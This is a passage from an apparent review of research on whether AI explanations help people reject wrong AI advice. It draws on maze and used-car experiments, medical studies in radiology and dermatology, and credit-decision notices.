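The separate assessments had the clearer effect on wrong advice, which people overrode 35.8% of the time when they saw the assessments and 41.9% when they didn't. All of this effect came from cases in which the photo and the written details led to the same verdict, and showing the assessments changed almost nothing when they disagreed. When they agreed, showing them cut overrides from 37.5% to 25.0%, although the researchers had made sure that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. The agreement was also much weaker evidence than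 agreement between two independent appraisers, because both assessments came from the same model.

### Seeing how the model works

People might catch more errors if they could see the model itself instead of a summary of its reasons. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports tests of this idea with 3,800 participants. The models all made the same predictions, but the experiments varied whether participants could see how the model calculated them and whether it displayed few or many inputs.

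People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following its predictions when that would have helped. People who saw a clear model were also worse at noticing and correcting its sizable mistakes, seemingly because they had too much information to deal with.

This result suggests that faithful explanations don't automatically reduce overreliance. A readable model is a completely faithful account of itself, yet here it made large errors harder to catch. The result doesn't undermine the asthma example, because researchers there examined a model's general rules before hospitals used it, whereas participants in these experiments had to judge individual predictions. A person can understand a formula without noticing that it gives a bad answer in a particular case.

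### Explanations with no content

To separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation, researchers can give some people one that contains no information, such as "the system recommends this option because its calculations favoured it". Drug trials use sugar pills for the same reason. According to Mishra and colleagues, a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues showed that empty explanations can increase trust.

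In two experiments reported in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave word puzzles to 469 people and told some of them that an adaptive AI was helping. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally difficult for everyone. People who believed they had help expected to do better, and after finishing they still thought they had.

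These studies show that appearances can raise trust and expectations, but neither shows whether people followed more wrong advice. Kosch and colleagues also tested belief in an AI, not in an explanation. Their work does expose a gap in the other experiments. Mishra and colleagues had no group that received empty explanations, so people may have followed right advice more often partly because there was a paragraph under the verdict, whatever it said.

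### Mazes in which people could check the answer

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues. Their cost-benefit model predicts that people will check advice when an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task. They tested it in five studies, in which a total of 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Its explanation was a highlighted route through the maze, which always crossed a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

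The first study used mazes of three sizes: 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. In the small mazes, the highlighted route had no detectable effect on overreliance. It made no clear difference in the medium mazes either, though the researchers had expected it to help there. In the large mazes, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. This fits the model, because people can solve a small maze quickly without help, while tracing a route through a large one takes much less effort than finding it.

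The researchers then made the explanation harder to check by giving some participants the same route as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to follow square by square. These directions did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. In another version, the highlighted route changed colour after crossing a wall, which made the error obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people do not follow advice once they can see that it is wrong.

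The fourth study tested whether people check more carefully when they have more to gain. The 114 participants earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of the mazes, so following it blindly cost people about a quarter of a cent per maze on average at the low bonus and 12 cents at the high one. Overreliance fell when the bonus was higher. The highlighted routes also reduced it, repeating the main result of the first study.

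In the final study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only a suggestion and earning fewer credits for a maze that also had an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. People therefore valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more effort, as the model predicts.

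A highlighted route is an unusually good explanation because it contains everything a person needs to verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems rarely produce such perfect explanations and that SHAP values do not necessarily show whether a prediction is true. Their studies show that an easily checked explanation can prevent errors, but not that the explanations required by law are easy to check.

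### Feedback on whether decisions were right

Another possibility is that most experiments give people no chance to learn how to use explanations. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared human-AI teams with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If a person scores 70, an AI 80 and the team 77, the team fails by this measure, even though the AI helped the person.

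On average, teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI gave explanations did not account for the differences between studies.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back to the 74 studies and recorded whether participants were told the correct answer after making their decisions. Only 10 had given anyone this feedback. When people had both explanations and feedback, human–AI teams outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better of the two by 0.31.

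Feedback plausibly helps people judge an AI's explanations. Someone who repeatedly sees an AI misjudge sarcastic reviews can learn to distrust explanations that treat sarcasm as praise. Without feedback, the same person has only the AI's account of why its answer is right. The maze studies are consistent with this, because participants practised with immediate feedback before the main test.

But the evidence for the benefit is thin. The positive figure comes from 24 results in four articles and has a plausible range of −0.18 to 0.48. The negative figure comes from 148 results and is more reliable. None of the studies assigned people at random to receive feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other characteristics one at a time and found results in the same direction each time, but they agree that only new experiments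 can establish the cause.

Another difficulty in using this result to defend explanations is that a team can succeed with explanations and feedback even when the explanations contribute nothing. In Bansal and colleagues' study, one of the four articles with both, teams did better than people or the AI alone, so the re-analysis counts them as a success. But the teams did just as well without explanations, and explanations still made people accept more wrong answers.

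Feedback is also hard to provide for many of the decisions that explanation requirements cover. A loan officer, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

### Why people follow explained advice

The cost-benefit model explains the maze results well, but it explains Bansal's less well. If an explanation is as hard to check as the task is to do, people who want to save effort should behave much as they would without it, as happened with the written directions. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal's review task was too easy for explanations to save much work, while the explanations of the admission test questions were too complicated. This could explain why the explanations didn't help, but not why people accepted more wrong answers.

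Persuasion would explain that increase. But if every explanation made advice more convincing, the written directions should have increased overreliance in the mazes, and they did not. Perhaps an explanation persuades people only when it seems to give a reason. A list of turns gives people no reason to believe the advice until they trace the route, whereas a note that a car has low mileage seems to justify a high price, even if the price is still too high.

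In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to measure several of these influences at once. They asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. About half also received SHAP values. The researchers counted harmful switches, in which someone changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and afterwards asked participants how they saw the system.

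People who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches, once the analysis allowed for their other opinions. But they also trusted its competence more and felt that it was more responsible for the outcome, and both of these opinions went with more harmful switches. In standardised units, the total is

−0.255 (transparency itself) + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173

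The helpful influences of transparency partly offset the harmful ones, which are larger. This could help explain why so many experiments find little overall effect. However, the researchers assigned only the explanations at random, so people who trusted the AI may have differed in other ways from those who did not. The effect of the explanations themselves was much less clear, because their correlation with harmful switches was only 0.105, which chance could produce in a sample of 200.

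Poursabzi-Sangdeh suggests that people missed large mistakes in clear models because of information overload. That may be right for those experiments, but it does not fit the used-car results. Participants who saw the photo and written details assessed separately had the same amount of information to read whether or not the assessments agreed, but they caught fewer errors only when the assessments agreed. They caught fewer because agreement looked reassuring, since overload should have reduced the number of errors caught in both cases.

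Explanations may also lead people to overestimate how well they understand a system. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues that found this effect. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, found a similar gap between confidence and knowledge when 236 people estimated house prices. Some participants received counterfactuals that gave a range for each feature, such as a floor area between 95 and 110 square metres, instead of a single value. Compared with people given no explanations, they made better estimates when they could see the AI's prediction and later chose the AI over their own judgement more often. But they were no better at guessing what the AI would predict for a new house.

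Röber and colleagues treat the greater reliance as a success. It probably was in this task, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the researchers do not report whether participants became better at rejecting the AI's bad estimates, so we cannot tell from this study whether the extra trust was well placed.

Correcting a false sense of understanding may not be enough. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants did understand the small, clear model better, yet did not use its predictions any better. They knew more about the model but had no new evidence about the case. In the large mazes, the highlighted route did not show people how the AI had searched for an exit, but it let them see whether the exit was right.

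Most likely, people check advice when checking is easy, and reject it if it is bad. When checking is difficult, they rely on impressions, and a plausible explanation can make the advice seem better. If so, the same person should benefit from some explanations and be misled by others. This account also suggests why designs that force people to think before accepting advice might work, since they make blind acceptance less convenient.

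Personality may also affect the balance, since people who enjoy difficult thinking might check more, but the evidence is weak. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not find that this trait changed how much explanations helped in the large mazes. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared feature attributions with summaries of a model's general rules in loan and hiring decisions. Feature attributions reduced overreliance among people who did not especially enjoy thinking but increased it among those who did, perhaps because analytical people are good at finding reasons to believe a wrong answer. However, the analysis covered only 133 decisions and had no group without explanations.

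### Paid volunteers and artificial errors

Most of these results come from people who took part online for small payments. Mishra and colleagues paid participants £2.50 for about 17 minutes, and Vasconcelos and colleagues usually paid $4 for 20 minutes, with no bonus for correct answers. Participants paid this way lose nothing by following bad advice and can finish sooner. In the bonus study, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more. Such experiments may therefore exaggerate how often a professional with a career at stake would accept a wrong answer, though professionals can also be tired or short of time.

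Volunteers may also lack the knowledge that would make an explanation useful. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often. A mechanic who reads that the AI based its verdict on a car's low mileage may know, unlike most buyers, that the gearbox in that type of car fails early. Tests with clinicians are therefore a better guide to whether explanations help in medicine.

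Another problem is that the error rates in these experiments are artificial. Matschak and colleagues trained a model that classified 98% of car prices correctly, then altered some of its inputs to produce errors that people could recognise, and chose cases so that the AI was wrong half the time. With the original model, a participant judging 12 cars would have seen an average of about 0.24 errors, too few to test whether explanations help people catch them. But people who see errors in half the cases have good reason to stay alert. A loan officer whose system has been right for weeks may have stopped checking its output, and an explanation that helps an alert reader may do nothing for someone who no longer reads it.

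Deliberate errors may also be unusually easy to spot. Every wrong route in the maze studies crossed a wall, but a real system can make a mistake that looks reasonable. This probably makes explanations appear more useful than they are in practice, whereas low pay and lack of expertise probably make them appear less useful. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the experiments were too short to show how habits develop. In half of the conditions in the 2024 meta-analysis, each person made 30 or fewer decisions, and all of the conditions took place in a laboratory or online.

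An experiment with a more realistic error rate would take much longer. Matschak and colleagues collected 1,200 decisions on wrong advice by asking 200 people to judge 12 cars each. To collect as many with an AI that was wrong only 2% of the time, they would have needed each person to judge 300 cars, which would take nearly six hours at the original participants' pace.

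## Evidence from medicine

Clinicians have expertise that most online volunteers lack, so they might make better use of explanations, but few researchers have checked. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a systematic review that found 37 studies applying explainable AI to images of skin cancer. Only three measured how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence. In experiments, clinicians usually judge cases on a screen, either from medical images alone or from vignettes, which are short descriptions of a patient, often with a scan or photo.

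### How badly wrong advice misleads doctors

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each one and believed that it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

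| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody rated these mammograms without a suggestion, so each gap includes the help from correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez notes that the simulated system was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. The study shows that wrong advice can sway even very experienced radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a screening clinic.

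Doctors who use an AI system can also miss what it misses. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. They found a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% with the AI's help. A box or heatmap around a finding can't prevent this kind of error, because the system has marked nothing.

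In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six vignettes to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. The physicians could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the gap on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

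The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but wrong advice still misled some physicians who took it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was presented as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

Neither Dratsch nor Qazi compared advice with and without explanations. Their results show how much harm there is for explanations to prevent.

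### Explanations of a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) tested the idea behind the FDA's guidance, that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation will catch its errors. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure. The vignettes included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

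The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% on two vignettes shown without AI. Another six vignettes included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions, and the other 231 saw only the predictions. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

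| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded). The 95% interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, was −2.7 to 7.2.

This interval excludes full protection, since even at its top end explanations would recover only 7.2 of the 11.3 lost points, a little under two thirds. It is consistent with a useful partial benefit, no benefit, or a small additional loss. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is slightly stronger than the data support. A hospital could safely conclude that it should not count on such explanations to make a biased model harmless.

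The experiment does not support the view that explanations mostly produce misplaced trust. If explanations had only made clinicians follow the AI more, they should have further reduced accuracy with the biased model. Instead, estimated accuracy was slightly higher with explanations, though the data are also consistent with explanations reducing it by up to 2.7 points.

The averages also suggest how common biased predictions would have to be before the AI did more harm than good. Without explanations, a gain of 2.9 points on standard predictions and a loss of 11.3 points on biased ones cancel out when about 20% of predictions are biased (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). With explanations, the break-even point is about 33%. Both thresholds are rough because each average is uncertain, but they show that a hospital might gain more from making biased predictions rarer than from explaining them.

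### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most favourable large experiment used written reasoning instead of heatmaps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (April 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a chain of thought that set out the reasoning step by step.

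Radiologists who saw the AI's chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its short answer. The second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, but its 95% interval was wide, from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

However, the groups differed in the accuracy of the answers they saw as well as in the explanation. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, and here GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with a chain of thought and 15 with the short answer. If the two outputs differed on only one case, and every radiologist who saw the right answer to it was correct while everyone who saw the wrong answer was not, that case alone would produce a gap of 5 points. Its actual contribution is probably smaller, since some radiologists would have rejected the wrong answer.

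| What radiologists saw | Model right | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The figures for the ranked list refer to its first diagnosis. Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation was correct.

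Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but the rates for wrong advice don't show this benefit over the short answer. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses that came with a chain of thought, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of those that came as a short answer. The chain of thought does look much safer than the ranked list, which may have given radiologists the impression that it covered every possibility. Much of the chain of thought's advantage over the short answer seems to come from radiologists following right advice more often.

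The radiologists' responses to correct diagnoses also make it doubtful that they were checking the steps. They followed these diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning contained a mistake and 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was correct. If they had been checking each step, a mistake should have made them more suspicious. Perhaps they already knew the answer in those cases, or read the reasoning mainly for reassurance.

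The researchers tried to remove the effect of the model's uneven accuracy in two ways. First, they looked only at cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct or incorrect in all three formats. In these cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the chain of thought and 89.6% with the short answer, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. They did best with the ranked list, at 95.8%. Spitzer and colleagues note that this method discards the cases in which the model's help made the most difference. It also leaves less data, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit.

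The other method supports their conclusion. They kept all the cases and used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of the format while allowing for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists still did better with the chain of thought than with the short answer (P = 0.016). The coefficient was 0.504, which means the chain of thought multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by about 1.66 (*e*^0.504). A radiologist's chance of being right would rise from 80% to about 87%, for example. But the estimate depends on only 20 cases, and few of them can have differed in correctness between these two formats.

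Together, these results give moderate evidence that written reasoning made good advice more useful to radiologists, but little evidence that it helped them reject bad advice. A safety argument for explanations depends on the second effect.

### Skin diagnoses by laypeople and doctors

Patients increasingly consult AI themselves, so they are both the user and the person affected. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how the public and doctors respond to explanations. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title.

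In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether photos showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photos, and the AI classified 10 of them correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence level. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

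| What laypeople saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. In every row, the loss from wrong advice was 1.5 to 1.7 times the gain from right advice. One would expect this if explanations made people follow the AI more without making them better at judging it. Wrong advice caused a larger loss with written explanations than with the prediction alone, and the difference was statistically significant but not overwhelmingly so (P = 0.035).

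Overall accuracy still rose most with written explanations, because the AI was usually right. Adding a written explanation to the prediction raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it raises overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). A company that measured only overall accuracy would adopt the written explanations, even though its customers would then catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

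An accuracy score also doesn't show which mistakes people avoided. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, which spares people worry and needless appointments. People improved much less at finding melanomas, which can be fatal if missed.

The written explanations could not have shown how the AI reached its prediction, because one model classified the photo and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for the result. When the classifier mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described features that seemed to fit, such as mismatched halves. It rarely invented features, but it usually described something ambiguous in the photo as a warning sign, which a layperson had no means of disputing. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

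In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They looked at photos of many skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI advice hardly changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians resist bad advice.

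The physicians may well have resisted the AI's bad advice better than laypeople did, but this result is weaker evidence of that than it appears. The physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could fall by at most 11.5 points, while the laypeople's started at 69.7% and could fall much further. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to a different one suggested by the AI would also show no change in accuracy, despite following bad advice.

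Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, which makes the comparison fairer. They called participants "deferential" if they got at least some cases right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). However, this label also covers people who ignored the AI and found those cases too difficult. Each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, so the label is a crude measure of how someone responds to advice.

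Adding written explanations to the AI's predictions did not make the physicians more accurate. AI raised their accuracy by 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 with the prediction alone, though chance could account for this difference. The explanations did help physicians know when their diagnoses were likely to be right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. This could matter for safety even if the diagnosis stays the same, because a doctor who rightly feels unsure can order a biopsy or refer the patient to a specialist.

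The order in which physicians saw the AI's answer and made their own diagnosis also seemed to matter. In the group with written explanations, the share who were deferential rose by 19 points when the AI's answer came first. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they know, but for someone less experienced it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". An explanation may have much the same effect on a physician who has not yet formed a view.

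### The count across studies

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 healthcare professionals. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and "no effect" may mean only that a study was too small to detect one. Still, the mixed results are hard to reconcile with any claim that explanations reliably help or reliably harm clinicians.

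The count also doesn't show what happened when the AI was wrong. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and two of those three were among the five that found better overall performance. So the pattern Xu found in laypeople, higher accuracy but more harm from wrong advice, also occurs among professionals. In two other studies in the review, clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained wrong advice, which is the effect a useful explanation should have.

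Some of the variation may come from the type of explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues with radiologists. Some saw local explanations, which pointed to features of the image they were reading, while others saw global explanations, which used prototypes, or typical examples. The local explanations led to higher accuracy and made radiologists more receptive to the AI's advice, largely without their noticing.

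This result fits the view that explanations help when they make advice easy to check, because a radiologist can judge a marked feature at once. It also fits the view that explanations persuade, because being more receptive to advice raises accuracy whenever most of the advice is right. Deciding between these views would require separate figures for right and wrong advice. The comparison also cannot show whether either type of explanation was better than none.

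Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which type of explanation works. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners explanations of lung diagnoses as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. They were choosing from only three diagnoses and averaged more than 95% correct even with the less reliable version of the AI, so no format could have helped much.

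Explanations had better results in studies of melanoma diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists used a system that marked regions of the skin and described them in words. They reported more trust in it, and more confidence in their diagnoses, than with conventional AI. More trust without more accuracy could be harmful, but a 2025 eye-tracking experiment found that explanations of this sort also improved dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 points compared with the same kind of AI without them. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for melanomas and for harmless moles, so a gain on one can't hide a larger loss on the other.) The improvement is small, and it doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors.

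### Whether expertise explains the pattern

The simplest account of these results is that experts can judge an explanation and novices can't. Good evidence shows that experts follow wrong advice less often. In Dratsch's study, wrong suggestions left inexperienced radiologists' accuracy 60 percentage points lower than right ones did, compared with 37 points for very experienced radiologists. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a sharper contrast among nine readers of brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable dropped from 63.3% to 23.3%, while among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%.

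The wider evidence is less consistent. In Jackson and colleagues' review, 11 studies looked at how expertise affected clinicians' actions. Four found that experts agreed with the AI less often than novices did, and seven found no clear relationship. A fall of 37 points is still very large, so hospitals can't rely on seniority to protect patients.

Resisting wrong advice also doesn't show that a clinician has made good use of an explanation, since someone who ignores the AI will resist its errors whether or not it explains them. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a system that recommends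 insulin doses and lists its reasons. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with its help. Senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed, but they too became more confident.

This result can be reconciled with the dermatology study, where explanations did most harm to those who knew least, if novices rely more than experts on whatever advice they receive. Novices would then gain more than experts when the advice is right and lose more when it is wrong, so whether a study finds a benefit would depend on how often its AI errs.

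There is little direct evidence that experts use explanations to tell right advice from wrong. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which explanations helped experts, but not non-experts, when the AI was uncertain. The physicians' better-calibrated confidence in Xu's study is consistent with that result. But Jackson's review also includes a study in which the experts who found explanations useful performed worse. In Spitzer's study, chain of thought did not clearly help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses, even though they had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience.

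Expertise therefore explains part of the pattern, mainly how much people follow the AI. It explains less about why some explanations help and others don't, which seems to depend at least as much on what the reader can check. A dermatologist can look at a marked border and see whether it is irregular, but a radiologist reading a plausible argument for a rare disease may have to work through the whole case again to find the flaw.

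### What vignettes leave out

Participants in most of these experiments could not examine the patient again, ask about family history, order a test or call a colleague, as a doctor in a clinic can when they doubt a diagnosis. Xu's physicians had only a photo, without the patient's age or medical history, and Spitzer's radiologists had case descriptions that averaged 55 words. Such experiments may therefore exaggerate how often wrong advice leads to a wrong diagnosis, since a later step in real care might catch the mistake.

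Other differences have the opposite effect. Qazi's physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, which gave them more time to read explanations than many doctors have. The AI also made frequent errors, as in the experiments with volunteers, and this probably kept the doctors more alert than they would be in a clinic. In Dratsch's study, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and in Jabbour's, half of the AI predictions came from the biased model.

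Vignettes can't show how habits change over months of use either. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose hospitals had introduced AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. In procedures without the AI, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in the patients or the season may explain the drop, so this is only tentative evidence that using the AI weakened the doctors' skills. But if doctors do lose skill, they will also become worse at judging the AI's explanations.

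In a study closer to real work, Kraft and colleagues asked eight sleep specialists to find arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings of patients. Each specialist had about twelve hours of data. They worked alone, with an opaque AI that only marked arousals, or with a transparent one that also displayed its confidence and the signals that had influenced it. When the specialists did their own scoring first and then used the AI to review it, their median performance in finding individual arousals was about 30% better with the transparent AI than with the opaque one.

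This is one of the most favourable results for explanations in medicine. The task suits them because a specialist can look at the highlighted stretch of signal and decide whether it shows an arousal. But the study had only eight participants, and the confidence display may account for some of the benefit. Performance was also measured as agreement with the scoring standard used to train the AI, so anything that made specialists agree more with the AI would tend to raise their scores. The transparent version took longer to use, and most participants preferred having help from the start to reviewing their work afterwards, even though review gave better results.

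None of these experiments measured whether explanations changed what happened to patients. Large trials of medical AI can measure effects on patients. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and the AI group had no more cancers found between screenings than the other group. But MASAI tested AI support as a whole and did not isolate the effect of explanations.

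A similar trial of explanations would have to be much larger. If explaining the AI's findings led radiologists to find another 0.5 cancers per 1,000 women, about a third of what the AI itself added, a trial would need roughly 420,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about eight times as many as MASAI had in each group.

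## Evidence from credit

Explanations of credit decisions usually go to the refused borrower, whereas those in medicine usually go to the clinician. The borrower may recognise wrong data but has to persuade someone else to correct it.

### From a refusal to a corrected file

Suppose an American bank refuses Ana a car loan after using a model to assess her application. The law requires the bank to give the principal reasons, and in practice lenders list no more than four (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*). Ana's notice lists late payments and too many recent applications for credit. She has always paid on time, so the first reason surprises her.

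A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a notice telling Ana that negative information contributed to the bank's decision. She has 60 days from the date of the notice to obtain more details (*Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook). Ana requests her file from the credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. She finds an unpaid card that belongs to someone with a similar name, and disputes it. The bureau removes the card and her score rises. She then applies again, because correcting the file does not reverse the bank's decision.

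Ana could find this error because she could compare the record with what she knew. She would have much more trouble finding other kinds of mistakes.

| What went wrong | What Ana can tell from her notice and file |
|---|---|
| Her file contains someone else's debt | She can recognise the error and dispute it |
| The model overestimates the risk of people with short credit histories | Her history really is short, so nothing looks wrong |
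| The model gives women worse scores than equally reliable men | She sees only her own refusal |
| The bank deliberately refused her because she is a woman | She learns this only if the bank admits it |

Discovering that a model misjudges people with short credit histories requires comparing its predictions with what many such borrowers later repaid. Notices are also meant to discourage discrimination, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this deterrent mainly targets direct discrimination. It gives a lender little reason to look for a bias it doesn't know its model has.

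### How often credit files are wrong

The best evidence on wrong data comes from a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. It recruited 1,001 people who resembled the general public in demographics and credit scores. A study associate helped them check 2,968 reports from the three national credit bureaus for errors. Participants disputed the errors they found, and the researchers compared their credit scores before and after.

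The trade magazine F&I and Showroom reported that about one in four participants found an error that might affect their score. For 20% of all participants, at least one bureau changed a report after a dispute. Scores changed for 13%, and for 5% the change was large enough to possibly affect whether they could get credit or on what terms. Disputes therefore often succeeded, but only about a quarter of the people who got a correction had an error that serious.

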